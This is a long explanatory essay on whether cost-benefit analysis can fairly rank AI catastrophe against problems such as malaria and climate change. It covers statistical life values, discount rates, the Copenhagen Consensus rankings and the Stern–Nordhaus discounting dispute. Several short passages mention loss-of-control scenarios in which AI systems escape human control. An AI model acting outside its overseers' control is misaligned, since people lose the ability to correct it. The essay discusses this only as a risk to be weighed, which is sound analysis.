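# Can cost-benefit analysis fairly rank AI safety against other global problems?

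## How cost-benefit ranking works and where AI catastrophe strains it

Governments and philanthropic funders have to choose whether to spend their next billion dollars on mosquito nets against malaria, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, or work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Economists usually compare such options through cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses of each policy in money, so that a death from malaria, a ruined harvest and a slightly lower chance of disaster are all measured in the same unit. Government departments use it for roads and pollution rules, and expert panels such as the Copenhagen Consensus have used it for global problems.

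Cost-benefit ranking suits malaria well because the disease kills people every year and researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without nets. An AI catastrophe has never happened, it might kill everyone, and many of the people who would lose out do not exist yet. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that societies may spend so little on catastrophic risks because people do not know what reducing them is worth in money, and so cannot compare it with other spending. Putting AI in the same cost-benefit table as malaria would solve that problem, but whether the comparison was fair would depend on how analysts built the table.

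### From probabilities to a ranking

Most policies have uncertain results, so analysts work with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A vaccine project with a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 500 lives. Someone who ranks purely by expected value would rank it equal to a project that is certain to save 500.

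Analysts convert lives into money using the value of a statistical life. They base it on willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Despite its name, the figure is not a price on any particular person's life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a standard example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million for studies with a base year of 2025.

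These figures come from small risks. The regulations that EPA has in mind lower a person's chance of death by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year. AI catastrophe could involve much larger risks. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told Gilson (2026) that if a life is worth $10 million, society should pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of one person dying. Society can afford this for one person because millions of others can share the cost. But US output per head is about $86,000 a year, so if every American faced the same 1% risk, the total would exceed the country's annual output. As the risk grows, multiplying it by the value of a life eventually gives more than people could pay.

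The last step is the benefit-cost ratio, the money value of a policy's benefits divided by its cost. A road barrier that costs $20 million and prevents six expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, has benefits of $60 million and a ratio of 3. A policy passes if its ratio is above 1. As the EPA explains, passing means that the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and the ratio doesn't show who gains and who loses.

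A funder with a billion dollars also needs the ratio for the next billion spent, which can differ greatly from the average so far. The first researchers on a neglected problem may each achieve more than the thousandth, or they may achieve nothing until the field is larger.

Some of the institutions that know benefit-cost ratios best are wary of ranking by them. One is HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, which is responsible for the Green Book, the government's manual for judging public spending. The ministry's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* states that a ratio below 1 is not automatically poor value, and that the ministry does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratios. A league table of malaria, climate and AI ranks them this way, across a much wider range of objectives than any one ministry handles.

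### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

Costs usually come now and benefits later. Analysts therefore scale future amounts down to a present value, dividing a net benefit that arrives in *t* years by (1 + r)^t. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate of that scaling. Many governments and economists derive it from a formula that takes its name from the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

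- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the part of the rate that counts welfare for less only because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, or how fast people are getting richer.
- η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. If η is 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much good from the same dollar.

The product ηg thus accounts for changes in wealth. If our grandchildren will be richer than we are, a dollar will do less for them than for us. Pure time preference is impatience, which this argument does not justify. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether a government may be impatient on behalf of people who are not yet born. Greaves surveys the arguments on both sides, and the dispute between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate damage was largely about which discount rate to use.

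HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance in force at the start of that year, applied the rule with δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for "catastrophic risk", which gave a rate of 3.5%. At that rate, £1 million of benefit in 30 years is worth about £356,000 today. The same benefit in 100 years is worth about £51,000, even though the guidance lowers the rate for distant years. Removing the 0.5% for pure time preference, a small and disputed parameter, raises that value by about half, to £77,000. In November, the University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the headline rate to 3%.

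That cut followed an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which also reconsidered the 1% allowance for catastrophic risk. The old allowance covered, among other things, disruption from natural disasters, and it lowered the value of every project's future benefits. This is reasonable for a bridge, since a disaster might leave nobody to cross it, but backwards for a pandemic programme, whose benefits come when disaster strikes and people are poor. Freeman and Groom therefore recommended a 1.5% rate for what they call social insurance, which would raise the present value of £1 million in 30 years from about £412,000 to £640,000.

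The lower rate seems to suit some kinds of AI safety work better than others. Work that softens an AI disaster for poorer survivors is insurance in this sense. But preventing extinction lets people go on living in a world that may be very rich, and the argument from poverty does not obviously apply there.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe, and what safety money buys

Discussions of AI catastrophe focus mainly on misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to do harm on a large scale, for example by designing a virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Either could cause a global catastrophe, which kills a large share of humanity, or an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or some other permanent loss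 of humanity's long-term potential. The distinction affects the cost-benefit calculation because survivors of a global catastrophe that isn't existential can rebuild and have descendants.

Spending on AI safety also covers several different measures. Some of it pays for research, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists topics ranging from assessing the risk of losing control to verifying that a system works as its designers specified. Some pays for testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Regulation can make such practices legal duties, though Bengio and colleagues found that they were still mostly voluntary as of early 2026. Another option is to delay AI development, through international agreements or a slower race between companies. Delay needs little money up front, but it forgoes whatever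 AI would have contributed in the meantime to medicine, science and incomes, and a ranking that counted only budgets would miss that loss.

### Four difficulties

An invented example shows how unreliable the method can be here. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive by 1 in 10,000, which avoids 800,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death avoided (an American figure, and high for the whole world), the benefit is $8 trillion and the benefit-cost ratio is 8,000, far above almost anything else a funder could buy. If the programme instead lowers the chance by 1 in 100 million, it avoids 80 expected deaths. The benefit is then $800 million and the ratio is 0.8, so the programme fails the test. Funders have no experiment or historical record from which to determine which of the two programmes they would be funding.

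Four features of the problem cause most of the trouble.

A probability distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. If a disaster ten times as deadly is only ten times as rare, disasters with a thousand, a million and a billion deaths all add the same amount to the expected loss, and the total depends on the largest disaster the analyst includes.

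Experts face deep uncertainty about AI catastrophe because they cannot agree on its probability or on the model for estimating it. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, whereas there is already solid data on some present harms.

Ordinary discount rates reduce the weight of harm to distant generations almost to nothing, while a rate of zero can let those generations outweigh everyone alive. Freeman and Groom recommend no standard rate beyond 125 years because they found that small changes in assumptions greatly change the results at very long horizons.

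A mistake that ends in extinction is irreversible, whereas a government that buys too few mosquito nets can buy more next year. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and a simple benefit-cost ratio leaves it out.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour caution about AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who wait for proof leave society exposed, while those who act early may entrench measures that don't work. A bad regulation is usually easier to undo than an extinction, but undoing it still takes effort, so an analyst who counts option value on one side of the comparison should also count it on the other.

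### Three meanings of "fairly"

People who argue about whether cost-benefit analysis treats AI fairly often have different complaints in mind.

One demand is that analysts apply the same rules to every problem. If they value a life at $10 million when a road barrier saves it, they should not use $1 million for malaria or $100 million for AI. Freeman and Groom take this view of discounting. They would not let public bodies choose their own rates unless a project's time span or risk differs, and then only on terms that the Treasury sets for all of them. The same rules can still produce different numbers for different projects. Freeman and Groom's lower rate for social insurance is consistent with this view because any project with the same pattern of benefits would qualify for it.

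A fair ranking should also not place a problem lower because it is hard to measure. The Institution of Civil Engineers complains that benefit-cost ratios often miss benefits that are difficult to measure, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to weigh effects that they cannot express in money alongside those they can. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) adds that policies meant to transform an economy change the conditions that forecasters rely on. Leaving out an unmeasured benefit of AI safety treats it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. But a funder who multiplies a guess by eight billion lives favors AI safety for being hard to measure, and malaria charities backed by careful trials could fairly object.

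The remaining requirement is to weigh everyone affected equally. The EPA applies one value of a statistical life regardless of age or income. Equal weighting is harder to sustain between countries. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a ranking that used local values would count a poor person's death for less than a rich person's. Some governments correct for income with welfare weights. Under the weights that Freeman and Groom recommend, a pound counts about 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income.

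Equal weight also raises the question of who has standing, the economists' term for whose benefits count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad through its effects on people who will exist anyway, so the billions whom extinction would prevent from being born add nothing to the total. Counting them can make the benefit far larger than in the example above. The compensation idea behind the benefit-cost test is little help here, since people in 2300 cannot pay back today's taxpayers.

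These demands can conflict. A funder who gives full weight to all future people may find that AI safety ranks above malaria prevention on almost any guess about the probabilities, while one who insists on the standard of evidence that malaria charities meet may never fund AI safety. The ten cases that follow test all three demands. In each, economists, philosophers or funders had to choose a probability, a discount rate or a population to count, and their choice shows which demands of fairness they kept and which they gave up.

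## The Copenhagen Consensus ranks the world's problems

In 2004 Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who was then director of Denmark's Environmental Assessment Institute, asked a panel of economists how governments should spend an extra $50 billion to improve the world. He ran the exercise with The Economist under the name Copenhagen Consensus. The panel put HIV/AIDS at the top and climate change at the bottom. Lomborg's organisation has since repeated the exercise in several forms, but it has never ranked AI catastrophe, mostly because of how it picks the candidates for ranking.

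### From 32 problems to 17 ranked proposals

Lomborg described the procedure in a talk transcribed as the Carnegie Council's *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2005). The organisers read four years of major United Nations publications, reasoning that the UN had probably described any big problem, and found 32. They then cut the list to ten: civil conflict, climate change, communicable diseases, education, financial instability, governance and corruption, hunger and malnutrition, migration, water and sanitation, and trade barriers. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively*, the panel of economists made that cut, while the Copenhagen Consensus Center also mentions focus groups. Lomborg joked that most people accept the ten and then add whatever they work on. The Economist noted at the time that reporters kept asking the panel why the list had nothing on the role of women.

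For each of the ten problems, a specialist wrote a "challenge paper" that proposed solutions and estimated their costs and benefits. Two more economists then criticised each paper. Lomborg told the Carnegie audience that the specialists were supposed to offer the most politically feasible solutions, the best academic ones and one "wacky idea". The papers contained 38 proposals in total.

Eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, met in Copenhagen for five days in May 2004 to judge the proposals. (The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *The Copenhagen Consensus* gives nine economists and four laureates, but the official results list eight names.) They questioned the authors and critics, then met in private. According to the Copenhagen Consensus results, each panellist ranked the proposals, and the final list was the median of the eight rankings. The panel relied mainly on costs and benefits,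 but also gave weight to humanitarian urgency and to whether institutions in poor countries could deliver. It ignored the political difficulty of getting a policy adopted. Lomborg had hoped for a number beside each proposal, but the panel refused to give any and sorted the proposals into four grades.

| Grade | Proposals, in order of rank |
|---|---|
| Very good | 1. HIV/AIDS control; 2. micronutrients; 3. free trade; 4. malaria control |
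| Good | 5. new farming technologies; 6–8. three water projects; 9. cheaper business start-ups |
| Fair | 10. skilled migration; 11. infant and child nutrition; 12. preventing low birth weight; 13. basic health services |
| Bad | 14. guest-worker programmes; 15. "optimal" carbon tax; 16. Kyoto Protocol; 17. "value-at-risk" carbon tax |

The Copenhagen Consensus (2005) summary recommends $27 billion for HIV/AIDS, $12 billion for malnutrition and $13 billion for malaria. The total, $52 billion, is slightly more than the imaginary budget. The panel expected the HIV money to prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010, at about $900 per infection.

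All three climate proposals ranked at the bottom because the panel thought their costs would probably exceed their benefits. The value-at-risk carbon tax, the closest thing on the list to insurance against catastrophe, came last. "Value at risk" is a finance term for the loss at the bad end of the range of possible outcomes. Lomborg described the proposal as a precautionary approach that meant cutting an enormous amount of carbon at once.

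Taking the median stops one eccentric panellist from moving the list, but it also ignores how much that panellist thinks is at stake. Suppose seven panellists put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 100,000 and the eighth puts it at 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 100,000, while the average is about 1 in 80, more than a thousand times higher. The 2004 panel took the median of ranks, not of probabilities, but the effect is similar. Seven people who rank a proposal low will outvote one who thinks it matters more than everything else combined, and this could decide the result for a fat-tailed risk.

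Lomborg wrote in Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* that the 2008 panel moved HIV prevention down because the world had made progress on it, and left the bottom of the list mostly unchanged. Micronutrients took first place. Research into low-carbon energy came 14th of 30 proposals, and emission cuts on their own came last. In 2012, a panel with an imaginary $75 billion to spend again put micronutrients first, and ranked research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) twelfth. Climate change's place in these rankings therefore depends on the proposed remedy, and the same would be true of AI.

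### Twelve policies and one ratio

In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of promises for 2030 with 169 targets. In 2023, at the halfway point, Lomborg's organisation, by then called the Copenhagen Consensus Center, asked economists which policies would do the most good for the money. The papers in *Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals* and Lomborg's book *Best Things First* recommend twelve policies. The policies cover tuberculosis, malaria, maternal and newborn health, nutrition, chronic disease, childhood vaccination, education, agricultural research, trade, skilled migration, land ownership and electronic procurement.

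In *12 cost-effective ways to help the world’s poorest*, Lomborg estimates that the twelve would cost $35 billion a year. Each year they would save more than four million lives and make the poorer half of the world a trillion dollars better off. The benefits would average more than $50 for each dollar spent.

One of the education policies shows how such ratios are calculated. In many Indian classrooms, children of the same age are years apart in what they can do. The Indian organisation Pratham tests them and, for one hour a day, groups them by level instead of age. In *If We Focus On All The Things That We Can't Fix*, Lomborg told Tandon (2026) that the programme costs about $13 per child per year and raises each child's lifetime earnings by about $10,000. He discounts that gain to a present value of $1,000. Dividing $1,000 by $13 gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 77.

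This assumes one year of the programme produces the whole gain. If the gain took four years, the cost would be $52 and the ratio about 19.

Reducing $10,000 to $1,000 also implies a high discount rate. Suppose the extra income comes as $250 a year for 40 years, starting 11 years from now. Discounting it to $1,000 takes a rate of nearly 10%, or somewhat less if most of the gain comes late in a career. At the 3.5% in the British guidance, the same income would be worth about $3,800 and the ratio would be about 290. The higher rate cuts the value of schooling to roughly a quarter of what it is at 3.5%, and would cut the value of a benefit a hundred years away to less than a three-hundredth. A project can apply one discount rate to everything, as the demand for equal rules requires, and still reduce the value of slow benefits far more than that of quick ones.

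Lomborg's totals also imply a rough value for a life. At $50 of benefit per dollar, spending $35 billion produces $1.75 trillion in benefits. If $1 trillion of that is extra income, $750 billion remains for four million lives, or about $190,000 each. The US Department of Transportation's figure is about 75 times as high, and this gap becomes a problem when one table includes both malaria and a threat to everybody.

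### Why AI never came before the panel

Neither AI catastrophe nor human extinction from any other cause appears among the ten challenges of 2004, the 17 proposals the panel ranked or the twelve policies of 2023. The omission was unsurprising in 2004, because the UN was not publishing reports about AI causing deaths. The Sustainable Development Goals also predate the AI systems that people now worry about.

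Starting from what governments have already agreed is important may be a deeper problem. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. If Leigh is right, a list of candidates taken from UN documents will tend to repeat the neglect that a global ranking ought to correct.

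If AI had been the eleventh challenge in 2004, though, the panel would probably have treated it as it treated civil war. The panellists agreed that civil wars cost even more than people generally assume, and that measures against them would rank very high if anyone could be confident that they would work. But the proposed measures did not persuade them, so they left civil war off the list. The panel dropped 21 of the 38 proposals because they were not detailed enough to evaluate, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Setting Global Priorities*.

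A proposal for AI safety would have run into the same objection. An author could have asked for, say, $1 billion a year for research on keeping AI systems under control. The panel would then have wanted to know how much that research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and nobody could have shown them. Tests for dangerous abilities give measurable results about a model, but it takes a long chain of guesses to turn those results into an estimate of lives saved. The benefit may also be a disaster that doesn't happen, and it would be hard to tell whether that disaster would have happened without the research.

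The 2004 panel was willing to support research. It ranked new farming technologies fifth and research on water use in farming eighth, both ahead of basic health services. But agricultural researchers can point to decades of rising crop yields. The panel was also willing to support acting before a disaster. One member's reasons for ranking HIV first included the disaster that seemed imminent in parts of Africa (Stokey (2004), in *Ranking the Opportunities*). But people could already see what was coming from African countries with high infection rates.

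One Laptop Per Child, a celebrated scheme to give children in poor countries cheap computers, shows why it makes sense to demand evidence. When researchers finally evaluated it, they found no effect on academic achievement (Lomborg 2023, *A children's education strategy that works*). A panel that ranked proposals by how important their subject sounded would have funded many such schemes.

Education also shows that exclusion can be temporary. The 2004 panel ranked no education proposals, noting that it is easy to waste large sums on them. By 2023, trials had shown that some kinds of teaching worked far better than others, and education was among the final twelve. The evidence for AI safety could partly improve in the same way. Researchers may learn which training methods make models more honest, or which tests catch dangerous behavior, but they can't run a trial with extinction as the outcome.

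The panel added that some of the unranked proposals might prove valuable after further study. But a funder working down the list would place them below even the lowest-ranked proposal. Lomborg accepted this when he told the Carnegie Council audience that "we shouldn't do things we don't know very much about".

Admission to the list matters so much because AI could have ranked at either end of it. The invented programme from the previous section spends $1 billion to lower the chance of everyone's death. Even if a life is valued at only $190,000, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 150, three times the average for the twelve policies. A reduction of 1 in 100 million gives 0.015, which is too low for any sensible panel to fund. The lack of an estimate for this reduction, rather than the project's low value of life, would have kept AI off the list.

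The panel's rule of leaving out political costs would have helped AI safety in the ranking. Because of that rule, free trade came third despite decades of resistance from farmers and manufacturers. An international agreement to slow down AI faces similar resistance, which the rule would also exclude, though the cost of the delay itself would still count.

### What Lomborg says about AI

Lomborg's public remarks about AI in 2025 and 2026 contain no estimate of the risk of catastrophe and no benefit-cost ratio for reducing it. In *AI, Energy, and the New Global Arms Race*, an interview with Chicago's Morning Answer, AI came up as a user of electricity, and Lomborg cautioned that it would account for only about 10% of the coming growth in world demand. In *Estamos gastando trilhões para reduzir a temperatura em quase nada*, an interview with Brazil's VEJA, AI came up as a tool for better forecasts.

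Lomborg's most relevant answer is about climate change. Tandon had asked him about the critics' point that the worst climate scenarios may be unlikely but could still happen. Lomborg replied that if a meteor were heading for Earth, we should drop everything else to stop it. But he said that we can't rule anything out completely, and that nobody can be perfectly safe without spending everything they have. By his account, NASA once offered Congress a plan to find 90% of the large asteroids that could hit Earth for about $10 billion, and another to find 99% for vastly more, and Congress chose the 90% plan. He then listed AI, along with Iran, North Korea and COVID, among the other problems that people neglect if they focus on one.

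Swarajya's *What If the Scariest Problems Aren't The Most Important Ones?* (2026) retells this answer and adds the question of why climate risk should justify unlimited spending if AI risk does not, given that Oxford researchers rated AI the greater existential threat. Lomborg does not make that comparison in the transcript, where his answer mentions AI in a single word.

The asteroid example supports analysing extinction risks more than it supports ignoring them. Congress paid to find the first 90% of the asteroids and stopped when more safety looked too expensive. Astronomers could tell Congress roughly how many asteroids there were and how many each plan would find. Nobody can make comparable estimates for AI, and Lomborg's argument against focusing on tiny probabilities only applies once someone has shown that the probability is tiny.

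Lomborg prefers to protect people from bad climate outcomes by making them richer, since rich countries cope better with floods and heat. Wealth would also help with some AI disasters, such as an engineered virus, which would kill fewer people in a rich country with good hospitals. It would help much less against AI systems that had escaped human control, and economic growth might even speed up their development.

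### The critics and the project's replies

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, an adviser to the UN on its development goals, declined an invitation to take part and became the project's most prominent critic. In *Seeking a global solution*, he argued that $50 billion was so little that it favored small, cheap schemes over large ones. Lomborg answered in Times Higher Education's *$50 billion* that more money would only allow the world to fund more items on the same list.

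Lomborg's reply works for projects that funders can buy a little at a time. If the first million bed nets are worth buying, the next million probably are too. But some projects do little until they are nearly complete. Sachs's example was basic health services, which ranked thirteenth even though the background papers warned that fighting particular diseases would require better health services in general. Lomborg conceded to the Carnegie Council audience that treating people with HIV needs a working health system, but argued that prevention was five to ten times cheaper. International control of AI looks like the same kind of project as basic health services. An inspection system covering half the world's large data centres may give much less than half the protection, so its rank could change with the budget.

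Critics also objected to who was on the panel. Sachs complained that its members had done little work on development. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, found them to be generally on the right and, where they had stated a view, opposed to the Kyoto Protocol. He thought the project was partly a real contribution and partly political propaganda, and pointed out that Lomborg, who chose the panel, had already argued for spending on clean water instead of climate. *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics*, by the historians Olsen and Andersen (2025), adds some support to this by tracing Lomborg's thinking to three American economists, one of whom, Thomas Schelling, sat on the panel.

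Lomborg's best evidence against bias is that other people reached similar results. Eighty students from 25 countries heard the same experts and also put disease and malnutrition at the top and global warming at the bottom. A panel assembled in Uganda by a Danish newspaper agreed as well. These results make it less likely that the ranking reflects unusual views among the eight economists. But they don't test the proposals themselves, because the students were given the same ones, and AI was not among them.

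The climatologist Stephen Schneider wanted ecologists, social scientists and philosophers on the panel. Lomborg replied that natural scientists had already contributed through the models, and that a malaria expert cannot say whether malaria matters more than climate. He has a fair point about expertise in one field, but comparing fields also takes judgements about what to value, which economists are no better trained to make than other people. When a member of the Carnegie audience raised this about future generations, Lomborg agreed that economists are not philosophers and said they could instead observe how societies weigh the future. This is circular for extinction risks, because if societies neglect the distant future, a discount rate based on their behavior will make the neglect look efficient.

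Tom Burke, a former director of Friends of the Earth, rejected the whole approach as "junk economics". Some critics say that the project compares apples and oranges. Lomborg replies that everyone who shops in a supermarket does that too, and so do governments whenever they divide a budget between hospitals and the arts. Refusing to compare leaves the choice to whoever lobbies best. This seems right as a defense of making comparisons, but it doesn't show that the panel had good enough numbers to make this one.

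Michael Grubb, an economist who works on climate policy, made a narrower complaint. He argued that no government planned to take the cost of cutting emissions out of its foreign aid, so the panel had invented a trade-off that nobody faced. Lomborg came close to granting this when asked whether President Bush had been right to reject Kyoto, saying it would be a different discussion if the United States simply kept the money. Similarly, a charitable foundation may really have to choose between AI safety and bed nets, but a safety rule for AI companies takes no money from the malaria budget.

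The climate result depended heavily on the discount rate. William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, argued for a low one. Lomborg showed the Carnegie audience that climate action paid off at low rates, though not dramatically, but not at 3.5%. Robert Mendelsohn, one of the paper's two official critics, objected to Cline's discount rate and damage estimates, and later worried that the project had "set up" climate change to fail by considering such a drastic proposal. Schelling also came to think it misleading to put climate last, and would have ranked a more modest proposal higher. The panel had shown interest in a carbon tax that started low and rose over time, but didn't rank it because no paper had examined it in detail. The dispute has continued, and Jendrischik (2026), in *Björn Lomborg*, cites an Oxford comparison in which a difference of 3.6 percentage points in the discount rate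 changes the result by $7 trillion.

Lomborg defended the panel's choice with an argument from Schelling, who reasoned that people in Bolivia or Congo in 2100 will probably be much richer than their great-grandparents were in 2005. They might think it odd that rich countries had spent so much to help them a little, when the same money could have helped their ancestors a great deal. This is a strong argument for putting malaria ahead of moderate warming, but it only works if people exist in 2100 and are rich, so it gives no reason to put malaria ahead of preventing extinction.

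## The Stern and Nordhaus dispute over discounting climate damage

The Copenhagen panel put climate change last in 2004, partly because it doubted William Cline's low discount rate. Two years later the Stern Review, a report for the British government, used a similarly low rate and came to the opposite conclusion. Nicholas Stern, then head of the government's economic service, and his team estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more. Avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1% of world output a year.

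William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for building the climate into models of long-run growth, had worked on the same question since the 1970s. He favored a low carbon price that rose slowly. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he argued that Stern's call for extreme immediate action depended decisively on a near-zero rate of pure time preference and a particular assumption about how much extra income is worth to richer people.

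### From a ton of carbon to a price

Nordhaus's model is called DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. It treats the world as a single economy that produces output from labor, machines and technology. Output causes emissions, which raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and after a delay the planet warms. Warming then destroys a share of output. In the 2007 version that share was roughly 0.28% multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, so 3°C cost about 2.5% of output and 6°C about 10%. (Whether 6°C could really be so mild is part of the later argument about fat-tailed warming.)

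Cutting emissions reduces the damage, but each further cut costs more than the last. DICE calculates the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest total discounted welfare over several centuries. Along that path, avoiding the last ton of carbon dioxide costs as much as the harm it would have done. Economists call the money value of that harm the social cost of carbon, and a tax set at that level is the model's optimal carbon price.

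### Running the numbers

Stern and Nordhaus chose different values for pure time preference (δ), growth (g) and η in the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 10 years | $870 billion | $585 billion |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

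At a century's distance, Stern's rate makes the damage worth 53 times as much as Nordhaus's does.

Both rates simplify the original models a little. Stern's team ran a different model many times with varying growth, so the Review had no single discount rate. The growth it assumed averaged 1.3%. In DICE, 5.5% is about the average return on capital over the first fifty years. The return falls later as growth slows, so applying 5.5% for a whole century somewhat exaggerates the gap. Earlier versions of DICE had a δ of 3% and an η of 1, which gives 5% with the same growth, so Nordhaus evidently cared more about the total rate than about the value of either δ or η.

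Impatience explains only about a third of the difference between the two rates, although the dispute is famous as an argument about impatience. Of the 4.1 percentage points between them, 1.4 come from δ and 2.7 from ηg. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 4.1% and the damage in 100 years would be worth $18 billion today, still far below Stern's $249 billion.

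Nordhaus tested the effect by putting Stern's δ and η into DICE. The optimal carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 per ton of carbon to about $360 (or from under $10 to nearly $100 per ton of carbon dioxide), and the optimal cut in emissions that year rose from 14% to 53%. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to about 3 so that the model matched investors' actual returns, and the price fell almost to where it had started. A planner can therefore care equally about all generations and still choose Nordhaus's modest policy, if the planner thinks extra money does little for people in a richer future.

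This experiment shows that discounting can account for most of the gap in carbon prices, but it doesn't show that Stern chose the wrong rate. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) blamed errors in the discounting literature partly on economists who pay too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage affects the discount rate through g, the growth rate in the Ramsey rule. Suppose warming is so severe that people get 1% poorer each year. Nordhaus's own δ and η then give a rate of 1.5% − 2%, or −0.5%, and $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $1.65 trillion today. An analyst who takes growth of 2% as given is assuming that such a catastrophe won't happen.

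### Is a later life worth less?

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they come later. A child born in 2126 will feel pain as much as one born in 2026, and her date of birth doesn't seem like a reason for her suffering to matter less. We would object if a government gave people less weight because of where they were born, and defenders of near-zero δ see no relevant difference when the reason is their date of birth.

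Stern accepted this argument and set δ at 0.1% rather than zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Though small, a 0.1% annual risk of extinction adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

One objection is that we are allowed to care more about people close to us. Parents spend more on their own children than on strangers, and few of us think this is wrong, so perhaps a generation may also favor itself and its children. But closeness doesn't fade at a steady 1.5% a year. I may have a special duty to my grandchildren, but it is hard to see why a stranger in 2150 should have a stronger claim on me than a stranger in 2250. A government also has less right than a parent to favor some people over others, because it spends everyone's money.

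The more worrying objection is that equal weight demands too much sacrifice from people alive now. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, agreed with Stern that we shouldn't discount the wellbeing of future generations just because they come later, but he objected to setting η at 1 (Dasgupta 2006). He imagined an economy in which investment earns 4% a year and is the only source of growth. Its best saving rate is (4 − δ) ÷ (4η), with δ in percent. With Stern's values the rate is 97.5%, so people would have to live on a fortieth of their income for the sake of richer descendants. Raising η to 3 lowers the rate to 32.5%.

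Stern replied that Dasgupta's economy has no technological progress. If new inventions will make our descendants richer anyway, we don't need to save nearly so much for them. This reply seems right about the 97.5% savings rate, which doesn't predict how much Stern's values would require us to save in the real world. But Dasgupta's broader point still holds, because η also determines how much we should care about inequality. When η is 1, taking 10% of a poor person's income is no worse than taking 10% of a rich person's, and many people who like Stern's climate policy would reject that.

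To show where a near-zero δ leads, Nordhaus imagined that scientists find a wrinkle in the climate that will reduce consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200. On Stern's assumptions, the world should give up as much as 56% of a year's consumption today, about $30 trillion, to remove it. The figure is so high because, with δ at 0.1%, the discounted losses after 2200 add up to more than 800 times one year's loss. With δ at 1.5% and η still at 1, the most the world should pay is about 0.4% of a year's consumption. A reader who finds the first answer absurd has a reason to doubt δ = 0.1%, though our intuitions may be bad at adding up small losses over thousands of years. The same doubt arises whenever someone multiplies a small probability of extinction by an enormous future.

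### The case for market returns

IPCC (2007), the UN climate panel's assessment, distinguishes a prescriptive approach, based on what discount rate people ought to use, from a descriptive one, based on how people actually save and invest. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach.

Nordhaus's best argument for a higher discount rate is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If spending $249 billion now would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, it is only just worth doing at Stern's rate. But if other investments earn 5.5%, the same $249 billion would grow to about $53 trillion in that time. We could let the damage happen, compensate the victims in full and leave them $52 trillion better off. Someone who cares about future people should want us to do that, whatever they think about the ethics of δ.

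No government has set up this fund, and even if one did, later governments would have a hundred years to spend it on something else. If the money we don't spend on cutting emissions goes on larger cars instead, future people get the damage and no compensation. I think this considerably weakens Nordhaus's argument as advice to a particular government, though the argument still gives that government a reason to ask whether schools or medical research would help future people more.

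Market returns are also a poor guide to what future people want, since future people cannot take part in today's markets. Market returns also differ by type of investment. Nordhaus's 5.5% is a return on capital, which pays investors partly for bearing risk, while safe government bonds pay much less. The fund does not help with damage that money cannot repair, such as deaths, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

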